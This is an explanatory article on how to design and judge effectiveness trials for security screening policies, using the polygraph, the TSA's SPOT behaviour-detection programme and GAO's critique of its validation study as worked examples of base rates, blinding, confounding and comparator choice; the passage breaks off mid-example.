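# Designing effectiveness trials for security screening and safeguard policies

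## What does it mean for a screening or safeguard policy to work?

A screening policy picks out some people, goods or requests for a closer check and lets the rest through. Examples include airport checkpoints, customs inspections, watch lists and the lie-detector tests that some governments give their employees. "Safeguard policy" is a broader term for any standing measure against misuse or harm, from a reinforced cockpit door to a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system. An effectiveness trial is a planned test of whether such a policy achieves its aim under working conditions, with ordinary staff and crowds, rather than under the ideal conditions of a laboratory.

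### Detection, deterrence and harm

Anyone who claims a policy works is claiming at least one of three effects. The policy may detect threats, as when an officer finds a gun in a bag. It may deter them, because a person who expects a search leaves the gun at home. Or it may reduce harm, so that fewer people die or fewer secrets reach a foreign government. Each effect can occur without the others. A reinforced cockpit door detects nobody, yet it can stop a hijacking. A sniffer dog that has lost its sense of smell may still deter smugglers who don't know this. A checkpoint that catches every gun may not reduce total harm if attackers move to a railway station instead.

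The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) covers six measures that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for US airport checkpoints, uses to detect, disrupt and deter threats. The TSA had some data on detecting or disrupting threats for four of the six, including baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs. It had no such data for its armed air marshals or for behaviour detection, in which officers watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. It had no data on deterrence for any of the six measures.

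A screening test that detects poorly may still deter people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports an expert committee's review of the science of lie detectors. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the chart whether the person is lying. The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate to pick spies out of a workforce. It also thought that polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring people and drawing out confessions, since those effects depend on what employees believe about the machine, even if the belief is false. However, it found a striking lack of scientific evidence on what produces deterrence. The committee weighed any such benefit against harms that the policy itself can cause, such as loyal staff leaving or losing their careers, and managers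 relaxing other precautions because they trust the machine. A measure of harm reduction therefore has to subtract the harm the policy causes from the harm it prevents.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate, base rate and precision

Detection is the easiest of these effects to quantify, and it requires four numbers. The hit rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of real threats that the policy flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of screened people or items that are real threats. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats.

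Hit rate and precision sound alike, and people often swap them. The hit rate starts from the spies and asks how many fail the test. Precision starts from the people who failed and asks how many are spies. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the two connect like this:

precision = (H × b) / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of everyone screened who are real threats and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are harmless but are flagged.

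A National Research Council committee considered a hypothetical case in which 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, all take a polygraph test. The committee assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person, so a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The examiners must also decide how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails, and the test's results vary greatly with that threshold. The counts below are the committee's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

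| | "Suspicious" threshold | "Friendly" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the suspicious threshold, 1,606 people fail, and 8 of them are spies. The test is fairly good by the standards of lie detection, since a spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent employee (80% against 16%). But innocent employees outnumber spies 999 to 1, so the test flags about 200 innocent people (999 divided by 5) for each spy it catches.

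The friendly threshold passes nearly all of the innocent employees, but also 8 of the 10 spies. It still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, while a test that passed everyone would score 99.9%. When threats are this rare, the percentage of correct classifications is a nearly worthless measure of how well a screen works.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. If one in 1,000 employees is a spy, then about one in 1,245 of those who pass at the friendly threshold is too. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that a person who passes is "cleared".

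If 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test and half of them are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail will be guilty, depending on the threshold. Precision depends on the population as well as the test, so a trial in which half of the participants are actors with hidden weapons will show far higher precision than officers will see in routine screening. The formula also assumes a fixed hit rate, but human searchers may miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search task similar to baggage X-ray screening, people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did.

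For half of the flagged employees to be spies, a better test that still caught 80% of spies would need a false alarm rate of about 0.08% instead of 16%, a two-hundredfold improvement. Real polygraphs are less accurate than the test in this example. The median accuracy index in the laboratory data assembled by the National Research Council was 0.86, and the committee thought the research overstated accuracy in the field, partly because conditions vary much less in the laboratory.

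Testing fewer people reduces the number of innocent people who fail, but it raises precision only if the people still tested are likelier to be spies than those no longer tested. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories prompted much of this debate, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The committee advised that agencies, if they used the test at all, should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for a personnel decision.

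### What seizures, arrests and quiet years leave out

Hit rates are hard to obtain outside worked examples, so officials often cite counts instead. The TSA (2025) announced that its officers had intercepted 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, about 94% of them loaded. Keeping those guns off planes has value, but the count is only the numerator of a hit rate. Officers would have missed about 740 guns if they caught 90% of those that passengers brought, and 6,678 if they caught half.

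There is some reason to worry about the weapons that screeners miss. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015), citing unnamed officials, reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover government teams tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints. Testers who set out to beat a checkpoint are presumably harder to catch than a traveller who forgot a pistol in a backpack, so the 4% detection rate in these tests is not a sound basis for estimating missed firearms from the firearm count. An unclassified summary of later tests by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the internal watchdog of the TSA's parent department, confirms weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures but gives no rates.

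The trend is also hard to interpret. The 2024 count was slightly below the 6,737 firearms of 2023, while the number of passengers at checkpoints rose by 5.3%, according to Fox Business' *Americans shatter air travel record in 2025* (2026). Guns found per passenger therefore fell by about 6%. Fewer passengers may have brought guns, or officers may have missed more of them, and the count is equally consistent with both explanations.

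Counts of people have the same gap and a second one. Fox News' *Noem touts TSA success after thousands with terror links barred from flights* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, praised TSA operations at Miami airport, citing more than 10,000 travellers kept off flights for suspected ties to narcoterrorism and another 85,000 who had links to terrorism or were on the watch list. One can't work out the precision without knowing how many of those people posed a danger, or the hit rate without knowing how many dangerous people flew anyway. When GAO looked in 2017, the TSA had no means of measuring how often its prescreening failed to recognise someone on a watch list. Noem also cited 24 arrests from more than 2,200 inspections by the airport's human trafficking unit, about one in 90. Whether that is a good yield depends on what officers would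 have found by inspecting 2,200 travellers at random, which can't be worked out from the total.

An absence of attacks is even weaker evidence. The air marshal service cost about $800 million in the 2015 fiscal year. Its officials told GAO that nobody had hijacked a US carrier since 2002 and offered this as evidence of deterrence, but they had nothing specific to connect the marshals with the result. Hardened cockpit doors, baggage screening and watch lists could also explain it, and when attempts are rare, a long period without attacks can happen by luck. The officials didn't know what would have happened in the same years with the same enemies but no marshals. Nobody can observe that directly, though GAO later noted that the TSA studied how adversaries change their plans in response to security measures from 2018 to 2021.

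### A fair comparison at one checkpoint

A trial uses a comparison to stand in for what would have happened without the policy. Suppose an airport wants to try having an officer ask each passenger two questions before the X-ray and send anyone whose answers seem odd to a hand search. The airport hopes this will find more prohibited items than standard screening does.

To test a new rule that adds questions to passenger screening, an airport first needs a control group of passengers who go through standard screening during the same weeks. Their results show roughly what would have happened without the questions. Standard screening is the comparator, the policy against which the airport tests the new rule.

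Now suppose the supervisor is short of staff and uses the questions only on weekday mornings. The travellers then are mostly business people who carry one small bag and know the rules, while families with pocket knives in their rucksacks come through at the weekend under the old procedure. The questions will look useless even if they help. This problem is called confounding. Another factor, here the kind of traveller, affects the result and also differs between the groups, so nobody can separate its effect from the policy's.

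Randomisation is the standard remedy. For each lane and each hour, a computer randomly selects whether officers ask the questions, and the supervisor cannot influence the choice. Given enough draws, business travellers, families and tired officers are present in similar proportions with and without the questions, and differences that nobody recorded are balanced too.

Random assignment can't correct for what people do once they know which group a case is in. An officer who hears that a bag belongs to a "suspicious" passenger may search it more thoroughly and find more for that reason alone. Blinding means keeping those who search, judge or take part from knowing which group a case belongs to. The airport could send bags from both groups to a separate room, where the searchers see only a number. It can't blind the officers who ask the questions, so it should keep them out of the searches.

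The polygraph literature shows why this is worth the effort. Some field studies included tests by examiners who already knew the evidence in the case, and the National Research Council counted this among the biases that probably inflated the results. Prior knowledge may also have inflated the results of covert tests at US airports. GAO reported that screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local TSA staff ran them at the same airports. The cause is unclear, but screeners may have recognised the local testers or heard that they were coming.

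Pre-specification means fixing the outcomes, sample size, exclusions and analysis in writing before anyone sees a result. For example, an airport might commit to counting prohibited items per 1,000 passengers over twelve weeks, excluding nail scissors. Without that commitment, a manager who likes the new rule could decide in week eleven to count nail scissors, or to drop a bad week as atypical.

Such a trial would show whether the questions lead officers to more items than standard screening does. It would not give a hit rate, because items that both procedures miss are not counted. Estimating the hit rate would also require officers to search a random sample of the passengers each procedure let through.

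### Feasibility pilots and effectiveness trials

The airport would be wise to run a pilot on two lanes before committing twelve weeks and several hundred staff to the main trial. Health researchers have not always agreed on what to call such studies. Eldridge, Bond and colleagues (2015) described these differing views in *Defining feasibility and pilot studies in preparation for randomised controlled trials* and developed a common framework, partly through a consensus survey of 93 participants. Researchers disagree less about the basic purpose of a feasibility study, which is to help them decide whether a main study can and should go ahead, and how to design it. According to *Evaluating the Feasibility of Technology-Based Interventions in Disability and Rehabilitation*, such studies commonly focus on process rather than outcomes, and researchers judge them against criteria for proceeding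 that they set in advance.

At the checkpoint, the pilot would check routine matters, such as whether officers ask the two questions as written, whether the supervisor follows the computer's draw when the queue reaches the doors, and how many search records come back blank. The airport might decide in advance to go ahead only if officers follow the draw in 95% of hours and the queue grows by less than five minutes. Unlike the pilot, an effectiveness trial tests whether the rule achieves its aim.

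The pilot is too small to show whether the questions work. Suppose officers find three prohibited items in the hours with questions and one in the same number of hours without. If the questions made no difference, and each of the four items was equally likely to turn up in either set of hours, a split at least that favourable to the new rule would still occur 5 times in 16. The four finds do give a first, rough idea of how rarely prohibited items turn up, and therefore of how long the full trial has to run.

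## Why did the US test of airport behaviour detection fail to settle the question?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, commissioned a comparison to find out whether the TSA's behaviour detection programme could pick out high-risk passengers. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 US airports did extra searches on 23,265 passengers chosen for how they looked or behaved, and on 71,589 supposedly chosen at random. The DHS report of April 2011 was very favourable to the programme. GAO repeated several of the analyses and concluded in November 2013 that the comparison couldn't show whether the programme worked. The biggest problem was that officers and police probably didn't check the two groups equally thoroughly, so a difference in what they found could come from the checking rather than from the passengers.

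### Points for suspicious behaviour

The TSA named the programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Officers worked in pairs at the checkpoint and checked the people in the queue against a list of 94 signs of stress, fear or deception. A later version of the list included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, according to GAO. Each sign carried points, which the officers added up in their heads. They spent less than 30 seconds on an average passenger. Both had to agree that a passenger was over the points threshold, but they could base this on different signs.

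A passenger who scored over the threshold went through "referral screening", which included a pat-down, a bag search, a check of travel documents and a casual conversation, and took about 13 minutes. The officers kept adding points during the conversation and called the police if the total passed a second, higher threshold. They also called the police, whatever the total, if they found something like a forged passport, a weapon or drugs. The police could question the passenger, check for a criminal record, make an arrest or decline to come.

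In the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals. They called the police about 8,700 times, and the police arrested 365 people, or 0.6% of those referred. The TSA used these counts to track the programme, but nobody knew how many arrests the same number of random searches would have led to, as with the trafficking arrests at Miami. The TSA also could not tell whether any referral had led to a terrorist, because other agencies rarely told it how their investigations ended.

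### $900 million before the results came in

The TSA first tried behaviour detection at Boston's Logan airport in 2003 and then at Providence and Portland, Maine, in 2004. GAO reported in 2010 that the TSA judged these pilots a success because the airports could train staff and fit the procedure into their routine. The TSA also pointed to striking finds, including two people carrying drugs and a traveller with several passports and a hidden luggage compartment, but it didn't compare these finds with what random searches would have turned up. The agency treated these feasibility pilots as grounds for a national programme. It sent 644 officers to 42 airports between November 2006 and June 2007. By the 2012 fiscal year it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million, most of it on staff.

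TSA and DHS officials agreed that the TSA had deployed behaviour detection before validating it. They said that the agency needed to address threats its other layers of security might miss, and that nobody had rigorously validated a large screening programme of this kind. The first reason has some merit, because an agency that fears an attack can't always wait for a trial. But the TSA added airports over several years, and it could have learned a good deal by randomising the order in which they joined.

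The point values came from professional judgement, informed by existing research and training courses. The TSA cited work by Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for studying how emotions show in behaviour. After reviewing the scoring system and watching officers at work, he told the auditors it wasn't clear that officers could use the points effectively in an airport, since nobody had done credible validation research. He also wanted to know how long an officer could watch a queue before getting tired, which the DHS study did not cover.

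### What the study compared

DHS hired a contractor in 2007 to design and run the validation study. The contractor had doubts about how well the TSA had defined the signs and proposed an initial study to define them more precisely, but the TSA went ahead with the validation study without it.

The contractor's sampling plan covered 143 of the 166 airports that then had SPOT, grouped by size, so that the results would hold for the whole programme. Because the full plan would have needed more time and effort, the TSA instead used 43 airports whose local officials had decided to take part. Managers at each airport also chose the checkpoints and times for randomly selecting passengers. In 2010 the plan was to select 130,000 passengers this way, but the final number was a little over half that.

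Under the random procedure, officers were to select the first passenger who crossed a marker at the entrance to the queue at set times. That passenger and any companions then had the full referral screening, regardless of points. For both groups, the contractor counted three outcomes: possession of forged documents, possession of any serious prohibited or illegal item (which includes forged documents), and arrest. As a fourth measure, it counted a passenger with any of these outcomes as "high-risk".

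The study used these outcomes as stand-ins for planned attacks, on the assumption that people trying to get something past security behave alike whether they are carrying cannabis or a bomb. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, had already warned in a 2008 report for the Department of Defense against treating success at catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success at catching terrorists.

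The contractor reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome. A DHS official told Congress in April 2011 that the figure was nine times. It is easy to hear this as a claim about how many high-risk passengers SPOT caught, but it compares the yield of two kinds of search. The connection with the hit rate is:

hit rate = (precision ÷ base rate) × share of passengers flagged

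Random selection has a precision equal to the base rate, so the term in brackets is SPOT's advantage over random selection. The other term, the share of passengers referred, was tiny. By GAO's figures, the 49 airports with 61,000 referrals handled roughly 880 million passengers in the same two years, so officers referred about one passenger in 14,500. If SPOT was nine times as good as random selection, officers referred about one in 1,600 high-risk passengers. If it was 52 times as good, they referred about one in 280. This calculation is rough because it applies a ratio from 2009 and 2010 to the traffic of later years. Still, even the highest ratio in the study is compatible with a programme that missed more than 99% of high-risk passengers.

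### One police threshold, two starting points

The auditors judged the study against *Designing Evaluations* (2012), their agency's guide to testing whether a public programme works. The guide sets out accepted practice on sampling, data collection, blinding and forming comparable groups. The 2012 edition came out after the study had ended, but it replaced a 1991 edition, and the practices at issue were not new.

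Arrests were the weakest outcome measure because an arrest at the checkpoint usually requires a police officer, and the two groups had very different chances of meeting one. The TSA keeps its thresholds secret, but suppose a passenger needed 6 points to be referred and 10 for TSA officers to call the police. A passenger chosen by SPOT would begin the search with at least 6 points and need at most 4 more, while a randomly chosen passenger would begin at or near zero and need all or nearly all 10. GAO told a House subcommittee that officers had therefore applied different criteria to the two groups.

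Suppose that one passenger in 200 in both groups has an outstanding arrest warrant, and that the police discover the warrant whenever they are called. Suppose also that officers call the police for 14% of the SPOT group, the actual rate in 2011 and 2012, and for 1% of the random group, a figure invented for this example. The police would then make 14 times as many warrant arrests per passenger in the SPOT group, even though the suspicious behaviour had nothing to do with warrants.

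The reasons for the real arrests fit this pattern. Every randomly selected passenger whom the police arrested had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither, and were arrested for outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry into the country. A randomly selected passenger with a warrant but nothing prohibited in their bag would probably have been allowed to continue to the gate, and the study would have recorded them as harmless.

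This is unequal verification, in which one group gets a more thorough check for the outcome being counted. It favoured SPOT here, and the auditors thought it might have inflated the arrest result considerably. They suggested calling the police, in both groups, only when the search turned up a serious prohibited or illegal item, which would have taken little extra effort.

### Officers who knew which passengers were random

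The second flaw, a lack of blinding, probably favoured SPOT too. The same officers selected and searched both groups, so they always knew why a passenger had been selected and may have searched the suspicious ones more thoroughly.

The contractor knew about this risk and trained officers to search everyone identically, but said it couldn't fully control what they did because they also had to carry out their normal SPOT duties. Officers were told to break off the random selections if they saw other passengers who needed watching. The auditors interviewed eight members of a committee of outside experts that DHS had convened to review the study. Four agreed that the lack of blinding might be a weakness, and the other four didn't comment on it. One member suggested having some officers select passengers and others search them without regard to how they had been chosen. According to the training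 materials, the TSA used behaviour detection officers for both groups to maintain normal security coverage.

Nobody measured whether the random searches were less thorough, or by how much. Any such difference could bias every outcome in the study, including the finds of forged documents and contraband that don't depend on the police.

GAO reports in a footnote that, according to the study, when arrests were left out SPOT was "slightly more likely" than random selection to identify people with forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items. That is hard to reconcile with a range of ratios whose lowest value is 4, but "slightly" may refer to the absolute difference. If random searches found contraband on 1 passenger in 1,000 and SPOT searches on 4 in 1,000, the ratio would be 4 and the difference 3 passengers in 1,000. Outsiders can't check this because the public version of the audit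 omits the detailed results, which the TSA classed as sensitive. In either case, the remaining advantage depends on searches by officers who weren't blind.

### Who counted as random, and when

Some of the errors could have biased the results against SPOT. At several airports, local officials decided on their own that it was unreasonable to put certain types of passengers through a referral search, and left them out of the random selection. The TSA has not disclosed which types, but the auditors described them as potentially lower-risk. Excluding low-risk people raises the share of high-risk people in the random group, which makes SPOT's advantage over random selection look smaller than it is.

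Other departures from the protocol could have biased the results in either direction. Officers at one airport made up a number, such as seven, and stopped the seventh passenger. At another, officers chose the passengers themselves, although a data coordinator was supposed to do it. People who choose "at random" in this way may tend to pick passengers who look suspicious, which would make random selection look more effective, or passengers who look unlikely to complain, which would probably make it look less effective.

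Random searches and SPOT referrals were also distributed differently over time. The study began with 24 airports, and one more joined in March. By July 2010 these airports were clearly not producing enough random cases, so the TSA added another 18. Random searches rose from 2,459 in June to 20,561 in August, while SPOT referrals rose much less. The totals below are sums of GAO's monthly figures.

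| Period | Random selection | SPOT selection |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to June 2010 | 17,692 (25%) | 12,753 (55%) |
| July to September 2010 | 43,968 (61%) | 7,687 (33%) |
| October 2010 | 9,929 (14%) | 2,825 (12%) |

The random group therefore consists mostly of summer travellers, and the SPOT group mostly of people who flew at other times. Suppose that SPOT was no better than chance. If high-risk passengers were half as common from July to September as in the other months, because of families on holiday, SPOT would still appear about 20% better than random selection. If they were twice as common in those months, it would appear about 18% worse. Differences this large can't produce a ratio of 9 or 52, but they matter a great deal if SPOT's true advantage is slight.

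Eighteen airports joined the test late, which has a similar effect. The months after they joined supplied 75% of the random cases but 45% of the SPOT cases, so these airports probably make up a larger share of the random group than of the SPOT group. Airports also differ a lot. In 2011 and 2012, the share of police referrals that ended in arrest ranged from 0 to 17% across airports. A fairer analysis would compare SPOT and random passengers within the same airport and month before combining the results, though it could not correct for the unequal searches.

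Supervision might have caught the improvised methods early, but the contractor visited most airports late or not at all. It visited eight of the 43 airports between February and April 2010 and another nine in September or October, the last two months of the study. By the end of August, officers had already collected 64% of the random cases. Nobody visited the remaining 26 airports, so it is unknown how many of them had invented their own version of random selection.

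### Neither a success nor a failure

The two flaws that probably mattered most, the police threshold and the lack of blinding, both favoured SPOT, which is a good reason to distrust the large ratios. SPOT may still have been better than chance, because the study could have overstated a real effect and some of its errors worked against SPOT. The auditors concluded that nobody could use the results to demonstrate that SPOT was effective, and that the share of high-risk passengers in the ordinary travelling public, which the random group was meant to measure, remained unknown.

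Even a perfectly run comparison with random selection would also not have shown why SPOT worked, if it did. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. In the first phase, staff were more likely to refer passengers for further questioning if they had been chosen for their behaviour than if they had been chosen at random. The two groups also differed in physical attributes, so in a second phase the researchers matched the comparison group on those attributes, and the difference in referral rates disappeared. The researchers concluded that the earlier difference was "more the result of profiling" than of watching behaviour.

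It is hard to say whether the same was true of SPOT, because its database had no field for race. The auditors interviewed 25 randomly selected officers at four airports. Of these, 20 had not seen colleagues profile passengers and 5 said it was happening where they worked. The department's inspector general investigated complaints at Boston and found no indication that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

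### Did any of the signs predict anything?

The second part of the validation study examined the individual signs. The contractor used records of 247,630 SPOT referrals at 175 airports between 2006 and 2010 to test 41 signs against each of the four outcomes. Each test used an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome such as arrest among passengers who showed the sign, divided by the odds among those who didn't. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely among passengers who showed the sign, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

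The contractor reported that 14 of the 41 signs had a positive and statistically significant link with at least one outcome, and that the other 27 had no consistent link with any. It had split the data into two random halves and analysed each separately to guard against chance results. The auditors repeated this and then ran the same tests on the full data, because forged documents and arrests were so rare that half the records gave little power to detect a link. In the full data, they found 18 signs with a positive link and 20 with a negative one. (Five signs had no link, so two must have been positive for one outcome and negative for another.) Officers used these 20 signs to find high-risk passengers, but for each sign, at least one high-risk outcome was less common among people who showed it than among people who didn't.

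Every passenger in the data had already been referred, so the comparison is only among people who seemed suspicious. Suppose one sign doubles the chance that a passenger is carrying drugs, another multiplies it by ten, and either is enough for a referral. Referred passengers with the weaker sign will be less likely to carry drugs than the other referred passengers, but more likely to than the average person in the queue. A negative link in these records therefore doesn't prove that a sign is useless at the checkpoint.

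The records were also poor. The database accepted no more than eight behaviours and six signs of deception for each passenger, although officers were looking for 94 signs, and it had no automatic checks for missing or impossible entries. In 2010, GAO had found that the number of passengers arrested at checkpoints didn't match the number recorded as arrested. The TSA later improved the database, but the study used data from before then. The auditors thought the records were too unreliable to show whether the signs could identify threats. They applied this judgement to the contractor's count of 14 and to their own counts of 18 and 20, which they had made to check the study.

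It was also unclear whether officers read the signs in the same way. Of the 25 officers interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Among 2,199 officers at the 49 airports, referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, with an average of 1.6, and at least 76 officers took part in no referrals in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else the auditors examined. Some variation is to be expected because passengers differ between airports. In 2010 DHS had planned to compare officers' scores with those of experts who rated the same passengers. Three years later the TSA still hadn't shown that its officers were consistent, and it scheduled a study of this for 2014.

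### What research on lie detection adds

With the field test inconclusive, the auditors also relied on laboratory research. They reviewed four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), which together covered more than 400 studies from six decades. In three of them, people who tried to tell lies from truths were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the fourth, no effect differed significantly from chance. One meta-analysis found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than untrained people. Another found that people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie, contrary to the common belief that liars fidget.

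DHS objected that most of this research took place in laboratories, where people told low-stakes lies. A suicide bomber at a checkpoint has much more to fear and might show it. The auditors replied that the meta-analyses covered a variety of settings, including some with high stakes, such as a police interview with a suspected murderer. Both points are fair, but neither establishes a hit rate for SPOT. Judging whether one person's statement is true is a different task from picking a few nervous people out of a crowd. The 54% figure is a reason to expect little from behavioural signs, but it can't replace a test at the checkpoint.

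The department also argued that SPOT was meant to detect simple emotions such as fear and stress, not lies or terrorists. Officers sent people who showed these emotions for a closer search. The department cited a 2008 National Research Council report, according to which the evidence that behaviour reveals a mental state is strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for something as complex as terrorist intent. But plenty of harmless people are afraid in airports, because they hate flying or are about to miss a plane. Even if officers recognise fear perfectly, this helps them find dangerous people only if fear is a useful guide to danger, and evidence for that is missing. The auditors added that the programme's own strategic plan referred to finding people who intend to do harm.

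The department had the stronger argument on one point. It complained that the audit ignored research on verbal cues, although talking to passengers was a large part of the officers' work. The auditors answered that these conversations came after officers had selected a passenger, so they could not be a basis for the selection. But the auditors' own diagram shows officers talking briefly with people in the queue before any referral. In 2010 GAO had described how officers used these exchanges to decide whether suspicious behaviour had an innocent explanation, which it usually did.

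### The dispute over the results

DHS maintained that the study's limitations were too small to bias the results or overturn the conclusion. It also said the auditors' statistical techniques had introduced errors and produced misleading results about the signs. The auditors replied that they had first used the contractor's own methods on the contractor's data.

The department also claimed the support of its expert committee, which it had set up after GAO recommended an independent panel in 2010. The committee's 12 members, drawn from research and law enforcement, met for a single day in February 2011 to evaluate the results. They heard briefings from the contractor, but for security reasons the TSA did not show them the list of signs, the data or the full final report. The TSA believed they didn't need these to assess the method. Several members felt that the restrictions had hampered their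 work.

According to DHS, the committee agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random screening, but the committee's own report was more guarded. Members had few concerns about how the contractor did its research, but several had reservations about the conclusions. They suggested leaving out some of the results or moving them to an appendix, and worried that people could easily misinterpret the findings. Reviewers can't confirm a study's numbers without seeing the data, though they can judge whether its design sounds reasonable.

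By then the TSA was already using the validation study's results. In December 2012 it completed an analysis of the programme's return on investment, which relied on the study as evidence that the officers were effective. The analysis also assumed, without a full explanation, that attacks would cause losses of $50 billion a year, equal to one attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 every year. A second analysis recommended 584 more officers for smaller airports, at a cost of about $42 million a year.

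GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding until it had scientifically validated evidence that behavioural signs could identify people who pose a threat. DHS refused, arguing that a cut would mean fewer officers, because more than 97% of the money went on pay and benefits, and that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. GAO replied that nobody knew what behaviour detection contributed, and took the matter to Congress.

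Since the study had proved nothing either way, this part of the dispute was about the burden of proof. The auditors relied on White House budget guidance, under which agencies should fund programmes that rigorous evaluation has found effective and fix or end those that have not shown results. The department wanted to keep the officers in place while it improved the method. That position would be easier to defend if the programme were cheap or new, but SPOT had by then been running nationally for more than six years.

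By 2017 the TSA had reduced the programme's funding and cut the list to 36 signs, and it gave the GAO auditors 178 sources in support of them. GAO checked every source and counted it as valid evidence only if it was original research that met accepted standards and applied to the sign in question. News articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites made up 137 of the 178. Another 21 were reviews and similar works without original data. Of the 20 pieces of original research, 5 did not meet accepted standards and 12 did not apply to the signs for which the TSA had cited them. The remaining 3 sources supported 8 of the 36 signs, and 7 of those 8 had only one source each. The TSA was still using the other 28 signs at its checkpoints without valid evidence for them.

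## What should the policy be compared with?

DHS compared SPOT with random selection. A security agency can also compare a measure with doing nothing, or with what it already does. These comparisons measure different things, so the same measure can look valuable in one and worthless in another.

### No policy, current policy or random selection

Comparing a measure with no measure shows whether it does any good. This is easy to arrange for an extra layer of security. For example, a trial can put behaviour detection officers at only some checkpoints while every passenger still goes through the X-ray. If the measure is the X-ray itself, hardly anyone would accept a trial that lets some passengers through without it.

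Comparing a new policy with the current one shows whether the change is worth making, which is usually what the agency must decide. An airport thinking of replacing its scanners needs to know whether the new model finds more than the old one. But a tie is hard to interpret, because two scanners will tie whether they each find 90% of knives or only 10%.

Comparing a policy with random selection of the same number of people shows whether its method of choosing them matters. Suppose officers pick out 200 nervous passengers, search them and find four knives. Searches of 200 randomly chosen passengers might have found four as well, in which case the officers' judgement added nothing. The two groups should be the same size because more searches find more items, whoever the passengers are. Some agencies already use random selection. GAO describes a 2013 paper by a European study group that listed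 it among the methods of behaviour detection programmes in the United States, Britain and France.

"Equal size" can mean an equal number of searches or an equal use of staff, and for SPOT the two are very different. The average officer made 1.6 referrals in 160 hours of work, which GAO calculated took up 0.2% of the officer's time. A pair of officers therefore made about 3.2 referrals in those hours. If the pair had spent all that time on random 13-minute searches instead of watching the queue, it could have completed about 740. Even if each SPOT referral was worth 52 random searches, the highest ratio DHS reported, the pair's referrals would be worth only about 170 random searches.

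This calculation favors random searching too much, because other staff usually did the pat-downs and few airports would want to delay 740 innocent passengers. Still, an agency should compare the methods over equal staff hours if it is mainly worried about staff costs, and over equal numbers of searches if it is mainly worried about the burden on passengers.

### How hard is it to beat chance?

Random selection can be harder to beat than it sounds. ASIS International's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009) reports a 2009 mathematical analysis by William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, which found that "strong profiling" was no better than purely random screening. Under strong profiling, a person who is 100 times as likely as a typical traveller to be a terrorist is also 100 times as likely to be searched. Officers then waste much of their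 effort repeatedly searching the same innocent members of the profiled group.

The result follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a given traveller is the one dangerous person, and s the probability that officers search this traveller on any one trip. The dangerous person will make 1/s trips on average, up to and including the first search. Averaging over everyone who might be the dangerous person gives:

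average number of trips before detection = sum of (p / s) over all travellers

With N travellers and K searches per round of trips, random selection sets s to K/N for everyone. The p's add up to 1, so the sum of p/s is N/K. Strong profiling sets s to K × p, so each traveller contributes 1/K and the sum is again N/K. The best choice is to make s proportional to the square root of p, which is a weaker form of profiling. The magazine Discover reported that Press also identified this option.

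Suppose 10,000 people travel regularly, and 100 of them are each 100 times as likely to be dangerous as any of the other 9,900. Suppose also that officers can search 100 people per round of trips.

| Selection | Average trips before detection | Chance of detection on the first trip |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 1% |
| In proportion to risk | 100 | 25% |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 60 | 5% |

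The tie between random selection and strong profiling applies to someone who travels many times, such as a drug courier, but not to a suicide bomber, who travels once. If officers knew everyone's risk, strong profiling would be 25 times as likely as random selection to stop the bomber. Press's calculation is therefore a poor argument against behaviour detection in general, but it is a good reason to decide which kind of offender a trial concerns before choosing the comparator. The calculation also assumes that the risks are known, whereas a trial of behaviour detection has to test whether officers can recognise risk at all.

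### When random selection is the wrong control

A policy can beat random selection for reasons unrelated to how it is supposed to work. Suppose that young men travelling alone make up 10% of passengers, and that 2% of these men carry contraband, compared with 0.5% of other passengers. Officers select people they believe are nervous. Nervous passengers are no more or less likely to carry contraband, but 60% of the people the officers select are young men travelling alone.

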